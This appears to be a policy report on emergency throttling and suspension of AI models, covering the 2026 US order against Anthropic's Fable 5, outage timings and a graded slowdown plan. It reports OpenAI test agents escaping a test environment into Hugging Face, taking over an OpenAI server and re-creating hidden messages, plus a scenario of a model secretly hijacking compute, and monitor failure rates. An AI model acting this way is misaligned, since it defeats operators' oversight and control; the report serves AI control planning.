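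The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a customer who sends a prompt gets back an answer but never receives the model's weights or code, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the authority at least plausible. But he points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

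The department issued the letter quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He also denied that Jassy's phone call was the basis for it, and said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases because every model can probably be jailbroken somehow. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

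The form of the order also ruled out throttling as a way to comply. If Anthropic had cut everyone's Fable 5 limits by 90 per cent, foreigners could still have used the model without a licence.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its records for the insurer would show an organization, a key and a count of tokens, but not which clerk scanned a letter or the clerk's citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered foreigners living in the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that many requests come from internal tools and autonomous agents, so a company might have to trace which of its employees could use the model indirectly.

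Anthropic could act much more precisely when the government named a specific customer. Several weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic knew which organizations had Mythos because it had chosen them.

An emergency order meant for part of the public can end up applying to everyone if the provider has never recorded who belongs to that part. For example, if an order required slowing all customers except hospitals, a company that didn't know which customers were hospitals might slow them too, for fear of violating the order.

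### From the letter to the last answer

The best evidence of when access ended comes from a script that Willison (2026) ran that evening. About once a minute, the script sent "hi" to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API and recorded whether the model replied. Copies of two status notices help fill in the earlier part of the evening. Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces AWS's.

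| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Axios, from a source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access | Pulsetic |
| 9:01 pm | Fable 5 still works in the chatbot and Claude Code | Willison |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Pingoru |
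| Just before 9:58 pm | The script gets its last answer | Willison |
| 9:59 pm | The script's next request fails | Willison |

The failed request came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter. That interval doesn't measure how long Anthropic needs to switch off a model, because it also includes time for lawyers to work out what the letter required, executives to decide how to comply, and someone to write a public statement and contact the cloud hosts. The status notice appeared about three and a half hours after the letter. Anthropic might have spent the remaining 69 minutes on technical work or waiting for something else, and the log doesn't show which.

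Willison's log also covers only his own account. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later, though Axios also puts the cut-off at about 10 pm. Willison's account lost access during the gap of about a minute between two requests.

The 90-minute deadline had expired at 2:30 pm, some seven and a half hours before the script failed. Anthropic missed it because it disagreed with the demand, not because its engineers were too slow. (An official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side describes the 1 pm call as coming without warning.)

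### A switch on the model

Willison's failed request returned the error code 404, "not found", with a message that Fable 5 was not available, a recommendation to use Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's statement. Customers who exceed a rate limit get a 429 instead, so Anthropic had evidently made the model unavailable without changing anyone's rate limits.

Taking the models offline was simpler than throttling them because nobody had to decide how much each customer could keep or find out how much each was using. It was easier for customers to understand, too, since the error message named a replacement and linked to the reason. Programs also usually treat a 404 as a fault in the request and give up, whereas a 429 means they can try again.

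Some software kept calling Fable 5 after the suspension. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, still offered the model in its chat product. Everyone who selected it got an error, and error rates stayed high until engineers released a fix that removed the model, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Users had to choose a different model by hand.

It is unclear what happened to answers that were already streaming. Willison's script requested only a short greeting each time, so it could not have shown an answer being cut off partway. A coding agent partway through a long task would probably have failed at its next step, because each step needs a new request. It could have continued if its software had a second model to fall back on.

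### How the cut reached other companies

AWS runs the inference on Amazon Bedrock, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to take the models offline there. AWS's notice covered all users in all regions. It appeared 36 minutes after Anthropic's and does not give the time requests stopped working. Anthropic later promised to restore the models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well, so those platforms must also have lost them, but it is unclear when.

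Companies that resell access were in a different position, because any requests they simply forwarded to Anthropic would fail whether or not they did anything. GitHub (2026) announced the same day that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot. Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells many developers' models through one gateway, suspended it for all users and warned that it did not know "if or when" access would return (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). Its competitor Netlify posted a notice at 4:25 am Eastern the next day that requests were failing, as Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records. That was nearly six and a half hours after Willison's cut-off, but the delay was probably in telling customers, not in stopping the model.

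So a developer can stop a whole chain of resellers by itself as long as the requests end up on its own servers. Where a cloud host runs the model, the developer needs the host's help. AWS evidently cooperated, but it had good reason to, because a government order backed the request and AWS's parent company had reported the problem.

### Where the demand went

Some of the demand probably moved to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic had suggested. At 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison's request failed, Anthropic began investigating elevated errors on that model. The errors had ended by 10:11, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

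A rush of displaced customers would explain this, but engineers could also have caused the errors by accident while disabling Fable 5. Anthropic's notice gives no cause. Coincidence looks unlikely, even though errors on Opus 4.8 were common. The incident history kept by IsDown (2026) lists six in the two weeks before the order, and at that rate the chance of one starting in any particular ten minutes is about 0.3 per cent.

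If most customers did switch, total inference may hardly have fallen. The government objected to only one model, so this did not matter to it, but it would matter a great deal if all of a company's models posed the same danger or if the aim were to reduce AI use generally.

Fable 5 was also unusually easy to do without. Few organizations could have reorganized their daily work around it in three days. GitHub was still rolling it out and had left it off by default for business customers. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals had been using it, but any that had could still use Opus 4.8 through the same account. If Anthropic had slowed every Claude model at once, the insurer would have had to find another provider, and if every provider had slowed down, the insurer's letters would have piled up. The June case doesn't show how customers would cope with such slowdowns, whether a company can lower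 thousands of customers' limits by a chosen amount, or whether competitors would do the same.

### The return

The models went offline in an evening and came back about two and a half weeks later. Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later, two House members from each party wrote to ask Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the restriction and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Their questions suggest that nobody outside the government knew how the order was supposed to end.

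A throttle might face the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide that the danger has passed before the provider raises the limits again.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the other model, but its users were known organizations that the government could approve by name.

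Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July and to AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*.

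The only usage limit in the episode was the cap on subscribers' use of Fable 5 after its return, and it seems to have been unrelated to safety. Willison attributes Anthropic's plan to remove the model from subscriptions to concerns about computing capacity.

The safety fix was a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless requests more often, especially in routine coding and debugging. Vercel therefore advised customers to name fallback models for when Fable 5 refused a request (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*).

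A filter suited this danger better than a throttle would have, because an attacker who wants one vulnerability in one program needs only one good answer. A throttle would have done more against somebody scanning thousands of programs. It might also have helped as a stopgap during the two and a half weeks of negotiation, but only if the government had been willing to allow some foreign use.

Anthropic has since proposed a shared scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers could put it to real use, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms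 the severity. It does not say whether these would include slowing the model down.

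## How quickly could a provider change limits everywhere?

The delay between a danger arising and the service slowing down has four parts. Somebody has to notice the danger, somebody has to decide to act, the new limits have to reach every server, and work that customers have already started has to finish. Most of the evidence on timing comes from companies' reports on their own accidents.

| Part of the delay | Quick case | Slow case |
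|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Minutes | Weeks |
| Deciding to act | 30 minutes | 5 hours or more |
| Spreading the new limits | Seconds | A week |
| Finishing work already started | Seconds | 24 hours |

The provider would probably take longest to notice the emergency, and next longest to decide what to do. Applying new limits everywhere would take a week only if the provider used its ordinary, cautious process for changing its systems. Work already submitted would keep running for 24 hours only if the provider forgot to stop batch jobs.

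### Noticing the danger

Errors set off automatic alarms, so providers notice a broken service quickly, but a dangerous model may not set off any because it keeps answering normally.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal team had seen signs of forbidden internet use in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, about seven weeks later and eight days after the models broke into Hugging Face. Part of the trouble was that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the earlier signs were.

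OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring, and it estimates that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A provider would therefore need a lot of extra computing power to watch every customer's requests as closely.

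Monitors also miss attacks. For a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks were missed in all ten trials, and only 8 were caught every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

### Deciding to act

In June 2026, Fable 5's last recorded answer came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the US government's letter to Anthropic. OpenAI took longer to respond to an alert in July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours and 34 minutes later, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. In the meantime, the models took control of one of OpenAI's own servers. Responders spent some of that time connecting the alert to the tests,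 in addition to deciding what to do.

OpenAI then adopted a procedure in which the most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's rule requires the activity to stop unless somebody can show that it is safe, whereas most companies keep a service running until somebody makes the case for stopping it. Under this rule, a false alarm that takes 40 minutes to explain will cause a pause, which OpenAI evidently accepts.

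The rule causes fairly little loss because it was written for OpenAI's own work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a rule for pausing a training run or an evaluation. Work on customer products continued during the two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August. The loss *L* in the earlier arithmetic is small when a company pauses an experiment and large when it cuts off a million customers. A 30-minute rule would therefore be easier to justify for throttling customers than for suspending them.

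OpenAI wants to take people out of some of these decisions. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This would reduce decision time to almost nothing. But if a provider shut down its customers' service the same way, every false alarm would cause an outage.

### Spreading the new limits

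An accident at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025 is the best evidence of how fast a quota change can spread. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's full report.

A system called Service Control checks, among other things, whether the customer behind each request to Google's APIs has any quota left. It runs separately in each region, and each region has its own database of quota rules. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies every rule change to all regions almost at once.

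On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of rule change, so the release never tested it. That rule change came two weeks later, at about 10:45 am Pacific time, with some fields left blank by mistake, and it reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, and Service Control crashed worldwide.

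The accident disrupted Gmail and dozens of cloud products, including the API for Google's Gemini models. Engineers started work within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. Google had built an emergency switch, which it calls a red button, to turn off the new check. The switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40.

Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database, and engineers had to slow the restarts down. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Vertex AI, Google's platform for serving models, did not fully recover until 6:18 pm.

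The faulty rule spread in a few seconds, which is encouraging for emergency throttling. Lowering a customer's quota is much the same kind of change, so Google could probably have lowered quotas worldwide in seconds in June 2025. Other providers' speed is less clear, because Anthropic's figure of about an hour covers only changes that customers make.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has published similar timings for two outages. On 5 December 2025, it changed a setting that reached its whole network in about a minute and broke sites accounting for 28 per cent of its web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). On 18 November, an oversized file that Cloudflare uses to recognize bots caused the outage. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on unrelated machines, happened to fail at the same time (Cloudflare, 2025).

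The table adds two outages at AI services. OpenAI (2026) gives some timings for one that affected ChatGPT, and Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) reproduces Google's report on the other. A faulty change to a system's settings caused each outage. All times run from the start of the outage.

| Outage | Noticed | Fix ready | Fix in place | Fully over |
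|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | 2 min | 25 min | 40 min | 2 h 40 min; some products later |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 56 min | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 3 min | 24 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| OpenAI, 3 February 2026 | Not given | Not given | 51 min in most regions | 2 h 53 min |
| Gemini API, 27 February 2026 | 17 min | Not given | Not given | 1 h 58 min |

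In the three outages with complete timings, the fix took between 24 minutes and almost 3 hours to prepare, then 15 minutes, 6 minutes and 1 minute to spread. A provider that wanted to slow down a dangerous model would have to work out which model and which customers to slow, but it would not have to find a fault in its software first.

### Why companies have made changes slower

Because a change that reaches every server in seconds can break them all just as quickly, companies prefer a staged rollout, in which they apply the change to a few servers, watch for trouble and then continue.

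Google Cloud rolls out changes to both code and settings in waves of servers, comparing the servers that have the change with those that don't. A rollout typically takes a week, and no new wave may start at night or on a weekend. The June 2026 order reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon. If Google had sent an emergency cut through this process that evening, the second wave could not have started until Monday.

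Google's quota rules evidently spread by a faster route in 2025. After the accident, Google promised to spread such data gradually, with enough time to catch errors, even where the business wants it everywhere immediately. Cloudflare said in 2026 that most of its internal configuration changes now spread in stages. OpenAI also plans longer testing periods to detect problems before a configuration change reaches all users.

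These are sensible responses to outages, but each could make an emergency brake slower. The delay doesn't have to be as long as a week. Suppose a provider applied a cut to 1 per cent of its servers, then to 10, 50 and 100 per cent, at ten-minute intervals. In the first half-hour, the cut would cover about 20 per cent of the service on average, which is roughly equivalent to applying the whole cut 24 minutes late. That delay is short compared with the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to start stopping its tests, and is worth accepting for a chance to catch a mistake.

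The safeguards in staged rollouts could also undo an emergency throttle. Google's process pauses or reverses a change when the servers that have it look unhealthy, and Cloudflare's new system can also reverse changes automatically. A throttle works by making servers refuse requests, so if the monitoring counts refusals as errors, it could reverse the throttle within minutes. An engineer could also reverse it, since Google tells staff who are handling an incident to undo a recent change if they can't rule it out as the cause. A provider would have to mark an emergency throttle as deliberate for both its software and its staff.

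The emergency control may itself be faulty. Cloudflare's December outage started when engineers used a "killswitch", a tool for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They followed the standard procedure and had used the tool several times before, but never on that type of rule. Doing so triggered an error that had been in the code for years. Similarly, the code that failed in Google's outage had passed through a careful release without ever running. An emergency throttle would also run rarely, so it could easily contain a fault of this kind.

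### When the quota check breaks

A provider has to choose in advance what its servers do if the system that checks quotas stops working. They can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, refusing them. Cloudflare also uses a third option, "fail stale", where the servers return to the last settings that worked.

Suppose a provider cuts the insurer's limit from 500,000 input tokens a minute to 25,000, and the new setting crashes the quota check:

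- If the check fails closed, the insurer gets no summaries at all.
- If it fails open, the insurer has no limit, and neither does anybody else.
- If it fails stale, the insurer goes back to 500,000 tokens a minute, and the provider may not notice that the cut has failed.

For ordinary business, failing open is usually better, because a few minutes of unmetered use costs the provider a little money, while a customer who is refused service may lose a day's work. Google's servers in effect failed closed in June 2025, and Google has promised to redesign Service Control so that it can still serve requests when a check fails.

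If the quota check failed during an emergency, the same design would let requests through when limits were most needed. Cutting the limits could itself cause the failure, because retries would add to the load on the quota system. Retries slowed recovery in OpenAI's February outage, and servers overloaded Google's quota database as they restarted in June 2025. An attacker who knew that the check failed open might also try to overload it.

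Some checks at AI providers fail closed, meaning that requests are refused when the check breaks. OpenAI reported that in another outage, the system that supports its rate limits became unhealthy, and Codex users received 429 errors even though they had not reached their limits. When a configuration change disrupted the safety filter for Google's Gemini models in February 2026, many customers received errors instead of answers. Pay-as-you-go customers mostly got 429 errors, and those with reserved capacity got 503 errors. A safety filter should probably fail closed, because letting requests past a broken filter could do more harm than refusing them.

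An emergency throttle would run on the same machinery as a billing control, though its purpose is closer to that of a safety filter. A provider could therefore change what happens when its quota check fails, along with the limits themselves. In normal times, a failed check could let requests through. During an emergency, each server could instead fall back on a small fixed allowance, so an insurer that relies on the service for summaries would still get some of them if the central usage count stopped working.

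### Work that has already started

A lower limit may not interrupt answers that are already being generated, much as two outages affected new requests more than existing use. In June 2025, new requests to Google's APIs failed while existing streaming services were unaffected, according to Google (2025). In November, most new logins through Cloudflare's login product failed, but people who were already logged in stayed logged in.

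This hardly matters for most customers, since even the longest answer in the earlier estimate would end within 27 minutes. But a host that lowered every limit on live requests and overlooked its batch queue could still be running old requests a day later.

Throttling an agent delays its work without ending it. The agent stops at its next step when its request is refused, but its notes and files remain, and it can continue from them when the limit allows. In the July incident, OpenAI's test agents had been leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. Responders rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Within three days the agents had found a way to leave messages there again. A provider that only paused a group of agents and later restored their limits might see the same behaviour return.

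Finding everything that is running can also be hard. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests on 19 July and had fully blocked new ones by 20 July. The company is now building tools to find and halt tests by type of work, agent or task, so that responders can stop them "quickly and conclusively". It presumably had no quick way to do this in July.

Right after the incident, OpenAI made a broader cut to its own inference by pausing its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly soon, then reviewed the paused jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. This is close to an emergency throttle, since it reduced inference to contain a danger and targeted the riskiest uses. But it affected only OpenAI's own researchers, who had no contracts and could not take their work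 to a competitor.

### Has anyone rehearsed it?

OpenAI's accounts of its new procedure do not describe a drill of an emergency cut, and it is unclear whether any other AI provider has published an account of one. OpenAI plans regular tests of its security controls and alarms. These would help it notice a danger, but would not show whether it could lower a million customers' limits in an afternoon.

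Cloudflare has held a drill for a related problem, an outage that locks engineers out of the tools they need to fix it. This can happen because Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products. Only a handful of people used to have emergency access. Cloudflare created backup ways into 18 important services and, on 7 April 2026, had more than 200 staff practise using them.

A provider that wanted to throttle its service could be locked out in the same way. During Cloudflare's November outage, changes to the settings of its login product either failed or spread very slowly. Google's June 2025 outage also took down its status page, which delayed its first public notice by about an hour. The risk would be greater if a model had broken into the provider's own systems, because responders might have to shut off some of the tools they would use to throttle the service.

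Cloudflare now tries some changes on its free customers first. An AI provider could start with a similarly small rehearsal, cutting the limits on its own staff's accounts by 90 per cent for an hour. The provider would learn how long the new limit took to reach every server, whether automatic monitoring triggered a rollback, and what happened to long answers and batch jobs already running.

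## How could a graded slowdown be built from these controls, and how much would it cut?

A provider that wanted to slow its service in stages would have to choose which control to tighten first and by how much. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that current proposals for stopping a dangerous AI system concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. The paper is about cutting off electricity, but its criticism also applies to rate limits.

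### Where the idea comes from

The main source for a graded response is *Deployment Corrections*, the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model once they have it. A company therefore needs ways to restrict a model that is already on sale, and the paper sorts these into five groups:

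- Restrict users, by blocking some or by admitting only those on a list.
- Limit how often people can use the model.
- Restrict what the model can do, for example by filtering its outputs or shortening the text it can take in at once.
- Restrict what people may use it for, or which other tools it can operate.
- Shut it down, by withdrawing it from sale, cutting the power or destroying it.

Frequency limits can apply to the prompts people send, the calls a model makes to other software, the number of end users, or the number of applications built on the model. Today's rate limits cover prompts well but slow an agent's actions only indirectly, because they count requests and tokens, and one response may contain several calls to other software. Anthropic's Managed Agents service has a limit that applies more directly to agents. Each organization can make 300 requests a minute to create agents,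 sessions and similar resources, separately from the ordinary limits. Anthropic could lower that number to slow the launch of new agents on the service without affecting a customer's other work.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages, adapted from computer security. In preparation, a company lists the threats it fears, sets thresholds for acting and agrees on backup arrangements with customers. In monitoring, it separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it contains the damage and then repairs the cause. Recovery means testing the repair, restoring service and working out why nobody foresaw the problem. (China's emergency law has almost the same four phases, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) considers how AI companies' safety policies could fit into them.)

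The paper recommends a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for drastic measures. The authority to use them could vary in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker may pull to stop the line. An AI company might let any engineer on duty tighten ramp limits but require an executive's approval to suspend a model.

The paper also predicts that companies will be reluctant to act. A company that restricts a model may break its customers' applications, lose revenue, and face legal claims if its contracts don't allow the restriction. Less careful competitors avoid these problems and may gain its customers. The paper suggests writing exceptions into uptime promises, so that companies aren't pressured to restore a dangerous model early. It also suggests covering some of the losses from a shared fund, like the clubs in which shipowners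 insure one another. The prediction about competitors has held up fairly well. In 2026, OpenAI courted customers who were unhappy with Anthropic's limits, though those limits had nothing to do with safety.

### What later work has added

*Beyond Training* treats rate limiting as a governance tool in its own right, because providers can change how much inference customers can use by adjusting quotas, without building new infrastructure. It gives rate limits, and the progression from throttling to suspension to termination, the top rating on its four-point readiness scale, which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The results for resistance to attack are much weaker. Of the 20 mechanisms surveyed, 13 would be adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against a moderately capable one and 3 against a highly capable one.

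O'Brien and colleagues left open how long each measure should last. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) partly answers this by distinguishing accidents from adversaries. If AI agents are interacting too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can slow them down and reset quickly, as trading halts do on stock markets. If an AI system is working against its operators, each restriction should stay until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it sooner would bring the danger back.

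The same 90 per cent cut could therefore last an hour in one emergency and a month in another. A provider may not know in the first hour which kind of emergency it faces. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and low rate limits could serve as a crude version of such a mode.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, also uses the paper's vocabulary. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The framework's measures include throttling a model's inference rate, user access or computing power, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill does not specify the order of the measures or the size of any cut.

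### Six steps

The table gives one possible sequence. It is an invented illustration, not a plan by O'Brien and colleagues or by any provider.

| Step | Who is hit | What it breaks | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze tier upgrades | Customers about to move up | Plans for growth | Turn automatic upgrades back on |
| 2. Tighten ramp limits | Customers whose use is rising fast | Product launches, sudden large jobs, moves from another provider | Restore the old step, after the other limits |
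| 3. Stop batch and low-priority work | Customers whose work can wait | Overnight reports and bulk processing | Release the queue gradually |
| 4. Cut standard limits | Customers near their limits | Live chatbots, coding agents, software sold to others | Raise the limits in stages |
| 5. Cut reserved capacity | Customers who paid for assurance | Critical products, and perhaps uptime promises | Restore the capacity and settle refunds |
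| 6. Suspend the model | Everyone who uses it | Anything without a backup | Repair, test and reopen, perhaps to a few customers first |

The first step is to freeze upgrades, which doesn't reduce anyone's current use but stops customers from paying to avoid the later cuts. For the same reason, the provider would have to pause new sign-ups and stop selling extra usage to subscribers. A customer close to its monthly spend cap may need an upgrade to keep using the service, so the provider could let spend caps rise while keeping rate limits where they are.

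Tightening ramp limits doesn't reduce current use either, though it could stop an attack from growing. It is hardest on honest customers who suddenly need more capacity, such as a hospital after a train crash. Anthropic's main API returns a separate error code when it refuses a request under a ramp limit, so customers' software could at least tell this step apart from an ordinary limit.

Stopping batch work is the first step that reduces inference. Customers can wait for these jobs for a while, but AWS gives a batch 24 hours to finish, so a longer stop could mean that some results never arrive.

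When a provider cuts its standard limits, it also has to cut any limits that are set separately. Anthropic's fast mode, for example, has its own rate limits and ramp limits for several models, including Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic overlooked these, a customer could resend its refused requests through fast mode.

Reserved capacity comes late in the sequence because customers have paid for it and many of them depend on it, even though cutting it reduces inference more reliably than cutting standard limits. The order therefore reflects the harm a false alarm would do more than how much each step reduces inference. This could be the wrong order in a fast-moving emergency, because a provider that waited 30 minutes after each step to see whether it had worked would take two and a half hours to reach step 6 and suspend the model. A provider with good evidence of a severe danger should start at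 step 6.

### A cut in limits is not an equal cut in use

Suppose three customers each have a limit of 1 million tokens a minute but use different amounts. When the limit falls, customers using more than the new limit drop to it, and the rest continue as before.

| | Use before | Limits cut by 50% | Limits cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Customer B | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
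| Customer C | 950,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,550,000 | 1,100,000 | 300,000 |
| Fall in use | | 29% | 81% |

Halving the limits affects only C, because the first part of a cut mostly removes unused allowance. To halve total use, the provider would have to cut the limits by about 66 per cent.

These figures assume steady use, but real use is uneven. Suppose a customer alternates between 900,000 tokens in one minute and 100,000 in the next, and the provider halves its limit to 500,000 tokens a minute. The customer can delay 400,000 tokens of work from each busy minute to the quiet minute that follows, so its total use does not fall. If its software drops refused requests instead of retrying them, its use falls by 40 per cent.

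A provider could get a more predictable result by basing the cut on each customer's recent use. It already tracks recent peaks for ramp limits, so it could set each customer's limit at, say, half their peak. This would affect A as well as C. It would also restrict a new attacker, whose peak is low, more than an established one. But a customer who had a quiet week would get an unusually low limit, and anyone who expected an emergency could raise their limit by using more beforehand.

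Anthropic already shows each organization a chart comparing its peak input in each hour with its limit, along with the share of input that comes from the cache. With the same data for all customers, Anthropic could estimate the effect of cutting limits before doing so.

### Caching can undo part of a cut

Because Anthropic leaves cached input out of the limit, a customer can soften a cut by caching more. If *L* is the limit on uncached input and *h* is the share of input that comes from the cache, the most input the customer can process is:

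*L* / (1 − *h*)

In the earlier example, a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and 80 per cent of its input cached can process 10 million tokens a minute in total. A 90 per cent cut lowers the limit to 200,000. If the customer changes nothing, it can then process 1 million, 90 per cent less than before. If it raises the cached share to 95 per cent, it can process 4 million, a fall of only 60 per cent. At 98 per cent, it could still process the full 10 million.

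Few customers could do this at will, because caching works only for text they send repeatedly. The insurer could cache its instructions but not its letters, which are all different. Coding agents can cache more of their input, since they often resend the same tool descriptions and conversation history, which Anthropic recommends caching. A cut in input limits might therefore be easiest to avoid for coding agents, the kind of use that people worry about most.

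The loophole is limited because cached input takes less computing and caching does not raise the separate limit on output. A provider that cut both the input and output limits would still restrict how much the model could write. It could also start counting cached input during an emergency, but the customer in the example would then drop from 10 million tokens to 200,000, a very harsh cut of 98 per cent.

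### What the whole sequence might remove

In this example, a hypothetical provider handles 100 units of inference, of which 15 are batch and low-priority work, 50 fall under standard limits and 35 use reserved capacity. Its standard customers resemble A, B and C, and its reserved customers, like the insurer, use 72 per cent of the capacity they have bought. The table shows how much inference would remain after each step, except the first two, which only prevent growth.

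| | Limits cut by 50% | Limits cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After stopping batch and low-priority work | 85 | 85 |
| After cutting standard limits | 70 | 45 |
| After cutting reserved capacity | 60 | 15 |

Stopping all batch work and halving every other limit would remove only 40 per cent of the inference. Cuts of 90 per cent would leave 45 units running if reserved customers were exempt, and 15 if they were included.

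The real figures could differ a lot, because providers do not publish how much inference each of these groups uses. The example also assumes that reserved customers cannot move their refused requests to unused standard limits, and that nobody catches up on delayed work later. It leaves out subscribers and the provider's own use.

### Whom to spare

Spending tiers do not identify hospitals or security teams, so a provider would need a separate list to spare them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend sorting customers in advance into individual, commercial and safety-critical users, and contacting the safety-critical group first. That group would include companies that make mental health or cybersecurity applications. In their scenario where a company cuts prompts per hour, it also calls safety-critical customers who are missing from the list and discusses other systems they could use.

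The people who most need the service may not be the provider's customers. A nurse may use software from a company that buys its AI from the provider, and the provider sees only the software company. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such users are harder to identify and that finding them may require identity checks and data sharing. The software company could pass the exemption on to its hospital clients, but only if it keeps their requests separate from those of its other clients.

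Cutting limits spares some essential users by accident. The hospital that spends $300 a month on sorting referrals probably uses a small part of its limit, as customer A does, so even a 90 per cent cut might not affect it. Unused allowance makes a cut weaker than it looks, but it also protects small essential users whom nobody has thought to put on a list. It would not protect a large medical software company, or anyone at all if the provider suspended the model.

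Exemptions weaken the slowdown. If 10 of the 35 reserved units in the example belonged to exempt customers, the 90 per cent cuts would remove 77 per cent of inference instead of 85. Exemptions may well be worth that loss if the danger comes from other users, but they are harder to justify if the model itself is at fault. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests to get more computing power for a task. An automatic trigger cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. This leaves the most sensitive customers connected to a model that nobody should trust, and they keep receiving answers that have nothing to do with their questions.

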